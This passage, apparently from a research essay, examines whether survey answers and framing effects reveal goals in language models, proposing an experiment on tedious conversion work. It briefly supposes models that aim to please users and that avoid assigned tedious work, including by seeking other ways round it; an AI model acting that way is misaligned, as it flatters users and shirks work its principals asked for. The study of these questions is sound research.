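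A model's choices can also become less consistent when it makes them as part of another task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make pairwise choices with no context, or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same across contexts. But the rates at which models would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten to one into about 25 to one, or four to one.

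The models also compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which had the more interesting culture. For 77% of country-trait pairs, the country's rank differed significantly between at least two contexts. Paraphrasing the question had much less effect. Some of the change may come from writing in a different voice, since the video script required the model to speak as the user. But models often write on users' behalf in ordinary use, so a survey without these contexts omits much of the behavior it is supposed to predict.

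Even perfectly consistent answers need not come from goals. A program that always picks the alphabetically first option would never produce a circular preference, and a set of utilities would fit its choices exactly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues, following Kahneman, that people's consistent choices need a psychological explanation just as much as their inconsistent ones do. A model's consistent answers could come from a goal, but they could also come from having learned which outcomes people usually rate more highly.

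*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) suggests that a model may need to infer what an author wanted in order to predict text well, because the text it learns from was written by people with beliefs and desires. Its answer to a survey question could then reflect the desires of a likely author, regardless of any goals the model itself has.

Inferring a model's actions from its goals is also doubtful, because survey rankings predict donation advice well but are a poor predictor of how hard a model works.

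### Can both arguments be right?

Nobody can consistently treat consistent answers as evidence for goals and inconsistent answers as no evidence at all. Let $G$ mean that a model has goals and $C$ that its answers are consistent. Then

$$P(G) = P(G \mid C)\,P(C) + P(G \mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)$$

If consistent answers to a survey raise the probability that a model has goals, inconsistent answers must lower it, because the probability before the survey is a weighted average of the probabilities after each result. Suppose the probability starts at 50%, and 80% of models with goals would answer consistently, compared with 60% of models without goals. Consistent answers then raise the probability to 57%, and inconsistent answers lower it to 33%.

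Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless treat coherent answers as evidence of a value system. Gu and colleagues suggest that if future models depart from their stated principles in systematic, context-dependent ways, this could be evidence of intentional states. If we accept both readings, only random answers would count against a model having goals.

### Is there a consistent chooser underneath the biases?

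The allowance argument often relies on the idea of a rational self whose choices would be consistent without errors. Some economists use this idea to decide what is good for people. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them, a method known as preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that this method assumes an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this agent would arrive at consistent preferences.

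Some choices are plainly mistakes. Someone who picks the more expensive of two tariffs for the same electricity presumably wanted to pay less. But when people selling a mug value it at more than twice as much as people choosing between a mug and money, nothing shows which valuation is wrong.

To test the idea of error-free choice, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has the feelings of an ordinary man called Joe but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. In a cafeteria, Joe picks cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake, but this may not settle which is better for him. If it doesn't, he can follow the same inclination as Joe without making a reasoning error. So even with every error removed, his choice could still depend on the display.

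Infante and colleagues criticise the philosopher Daniel Hausman's defence of purification, and he replied to their paper. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and not to any reasoning process inside her. This may rescue purification as an ideal, but it doesn't show that anyone already has the preferences the ideal describes. Thoma (2020) likewise notes that real people's choices often can't be represented by a single set of preferences.

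The results of Trhlik and colleagues count against the equivalent idea for models, that they have true goals underneath their sensitivity to prompts which a bare question could reveal. With no context, all five models favoured countries of the Global North more than they did on average across the contexts, so the bare question was another context with its own slant.

Choices that depend on context can still serve a steady goal. For example, a host who wants her guests to be comfortable may offer tea to one and coffee to another. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that a model's varied behaviour might come from one underlying goal, such as pleasing the user. They also suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own goals. The agent in a chess conversation would then aim to win, and would have no goals concerning the poetry the model wrote the day before.

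A model could have goals and still give unstable answers if it aims to please the user or if each conversation is a separate agent, but both possibilities make surveys harder to use. If the model aims to please the user, its answers show what it expects the user to like. If each conversation is a separate agent, a survey of thousands of new conversations combines answers from thousands of agents, and the resulting ranking might not match the preferences of any of them.

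### Is a preference that appears only in surveys a goal?

Zhou and Ackerman argue that surveys of this kind don't reveal "desires" that motivate a model, because models did no better work when promised the outcomes they preferred. Similarly, if a person always ranks pandas above tigers but never does anything for either, we would say she has an opinion about pandas, but it would be a stretch to call saving them one of her goals.

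The objection is strong on Stalnaker's definition, because a disposition to type "A" when asked about pandas is much narrower than a disposition to bring about their survival. Wang and colleagues define a preference less demandingly, as a disposition to choose one thing over another. That definition suits their experiment, where the choice determined which task the model had to do, but it doesn't make a ranking of imaginary outcomes a goal.

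The objection only goes so far, because much of what chatbots do is give answers. A model that favours one charity whenever a user asks for advice could redirect a lot of money, even if it does nothing else for that charity. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences aren't necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable when the model would have to work harder to promote an outcome, but less so when its answer decides the outcome.

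Philosophers disagree about whether models can have desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that almost all the theories it considers suggest that language agents can have beliefs and desires. These theories range from dispositionalism, on which a desire is a tendency to act in certain ways, to representationalism, which also requires the right internal states. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the view that models only pass on human content, as libraries do, but then argue that it has trouble explaining how models can use words to refer to new things.

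By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, and that models can't plausibly have them. If they are right, "I prefer A" isn't a statement about the model's preferences, and researchers can't treat it as one in a survey. The argument is less of a problem for experiments in which the choice has an effect, because researchers can record which task a model takes on without deciding what its words mean.

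### Four cases under one standard

If we apply one standard to people and models, whatever counts as evidence of goals in people counts equally in models. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that neural mechanisms produce human speech too, and asks whether models, like people, answer for a reason. A mechanical account of how a model produces text therefore doesn't rule out goals. But the same standard also requires the same kinds of evidence, and for people we have far more than survey answers.

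Suppose first that human biases fade when choices matter. Survey answers are then inaccurate measures of people's real preferences. We could say the same of a model only after seeing its own biases fade, so the human evidence wouldn't tell us whether models have goals. It would still weaken the consistency argument, because if people's survey answers can differ from the choices they make when it matters, a model's answers might too.

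People clearly have goals, so if human biases persist, lasting inconsistency doesn't rule out having goals. A framing effect in a model's answers then wouldn't prove that the model has no goals, but this gives no reason to think that it has them.

The case for ascribing goals to a model is strongest if its biases fade when its choices have consequences. Economists who believe in discovered preferences take this pattern in people as a sign of underlying preferences, and by the same standard it would be a sign of them in models. But the support is modest, because a model that calculates expected values will choose consistently for whatever quantity the prompt names, so its consistency is little evidence of what it wants. Training that penalises inconsistency could also make its choices consistent. The evidence would be stronger if the model also pursued the same outcome by other means.

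Persistent biases in a model don't show that it lacks goals, since philosophers and professional traders have such biases too. In general, they aren't evidence that it has goals either. But a bias can be evidence against a particular goal. If a model always takes the sure option under one wording and always gambles under the other, whatever the odds, then a preference for safety or for risk explains none of its choices.

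### Three different inferences

Researchers may want to know whether a model has a goal, what the goal is, or how the model will act in a particular deployment. Each question requires different evidence.

Consistent survey answers are neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a model has a goal. Researchers need to see it reach the same outcome in different ways, especially when the usual way is blocked. Agents that write software often do this when a test fails and they revise the code and try again. Goldstein and Levinstein think it natural to describe such agents as having desires, but they list several complications. The user's prompt sets the goal, each session starts without memories, and training may leave a mix of tendencies with no clear order of priority. They also note that researchers can examine a model's internal workings directly, which could eventually show whether it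 represents a goal that guides its behaviour.

Identifying the goal is harder, because different goals can lead to the same choices. If a model gives cautious medical advice, its goal could be to protect the patient or to avoid complaints, or it could be following a rule. Researchers need situations in which these explanations predict different choices. Framing effects are the biggest obstacle to identifying a goal. If a model's choice reverses when the same options are worded differently, its answers can't show which option it favours, even if it does have goals.

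Predicting how a model will behave in a deployment doesn't require inferring its goals. A shop could predict that an agent will keep a preselected product without knowing why, as long as the test resembles the deployment. A framing effect that lasts does no harm if the test uses the wording the agent will see, but one that fades in use makes survey results misleading. Mikaelson and colleagues say that a model that adjusts its risk attitude to each context may serve users better, but that tests in one context will then predict less about its behaviour in another. They also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict how models will act as agents.

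### A test that crosses wording with consequences

The missing experiment is to give a model the same choice in two wordings, both as a survey question and as a task with consequences. Tedious work would be a convenient consequence because most models in Wang and colleagues' study avoided it and researchers can easily make a model do it.

Suppose a model has 120 temperatures to convert. In one wording, it can have exactly 40 removed for certain, or take a one-third chance of having all 120 removed and a two-thirds chance of having none removed. The other wording describes the same choice in terms of the work that remains. The model can do exactly 80 conversions for certain, or take a one-third chance of doing none and a two-thirds chance of doing all 120. The word "exactly" rules out the reading "at least 40".

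In the survey version, the model is told that it won't do any conversions. In the task version, a computer carries out the choice and the model does whatever remains on the list. Each choice takes place in a new conversation, with the options in random order.

Both options remove 40 conversions on average, so the researchers should compare certainty equivalents and not just percentages. They would vary the number removed for certain, here from 20 to 60, until the model switches. If $C$ is the certainty equivalent, the framing effect in each version of the test is

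$$F = C_{\text{remaining}} - C_{\text{removed}}$$

A positive $F$ matches the human pattern of accepting a smaller sure gain when the wording describes gains. The difference between $F$ in the survey and $F$ in the task is the hypothetical bias in the framing effect.

Several checks are necessary before anyone interprets the results:

- The model should choose 80 conversions over 120 when there is no gamble. If it doesn't mind the work, its certainty equivalent says nothing about avoiding it.
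- It should take the sure option when that removes 115 conversions and gamble when it removes only 5. Otherwise a finding of no framing effect could just mean that the model ignored the numbers.
- Both versions should start with a few conversions. In the task version, the model should first choose how many to do and then do them, so that it has reason to believe that its later choice will count.
- A separate run should let the model say that it has no preference. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed such answers, models gave them in 48% to 100% of abstract comparisons.

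The researchers should also use several tedious tasks and several paraphrases of each wording. It is less of a problem than usual if the model suspects a test because, as Wang and colleagues argue, a model that has to do the work faces the consequence either way.

The table gives invented certainty equivalents for five possible outcomes.

| Framing effect | Survey, "removed" | Survey, "remaining" | Task, "removed" | Task, "remaining" |
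|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fades in the task | 30 | 50 | 34 | 34 |
| Persists | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Appears only in the task | 40 | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Absent, but caution grows | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Absent, nothing changes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the effect fades, the model's inconsistent survey answers would be a poor reason to deny that it has goals, just as they would be for people whose biases fade. If the model settles on 34, below the gamble's average of 40, it shows a steady aversion to risk that simple calculation wouldn't produce, whereas calculation alone could explain an answer of 40.

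If the effect persists, the model's choices depend on wording even when it faces their consequences. The survey would predict its behaviour well when the wording was the same. As with the mug, though, nothing would show whether its true valuation was 30 or 50. The model could still have the goal of avoiding tedious work.

An effect that appears only in the task would be the worst result for the consistency argument, because the model's survey answers would be perfectly consistent but its choices would change with the wording once they mattered. This could happen if the model treats the survey as an arithmetic problem and the task as a job.

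If the model becomes more cautious under both wordings, its answers are consistent within each version, but the survey still gives the wrong prediction. Researchers could correct for this if the shift were similar across many tasks. If nothing changes, the survey is a good guide to this choice. The result is still weak evidence about the model's goals, because the model may only be calculating averages.

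None of these outcomes would be enough to show that the model has a goal of avoiding tedious work. To show that, the researchers would have to give it other ways to avoid the work, such as asking the user for a shorter list or writing a program to do the conversions. If the model used whichever way was available, and stopped looking for one when the work was interesting, its behaviour would be hard to describe without mentioning a goal. To predict its behaviour in an office, the researchers would still need to repeat the test with the documents, tools and instructions it would have there.
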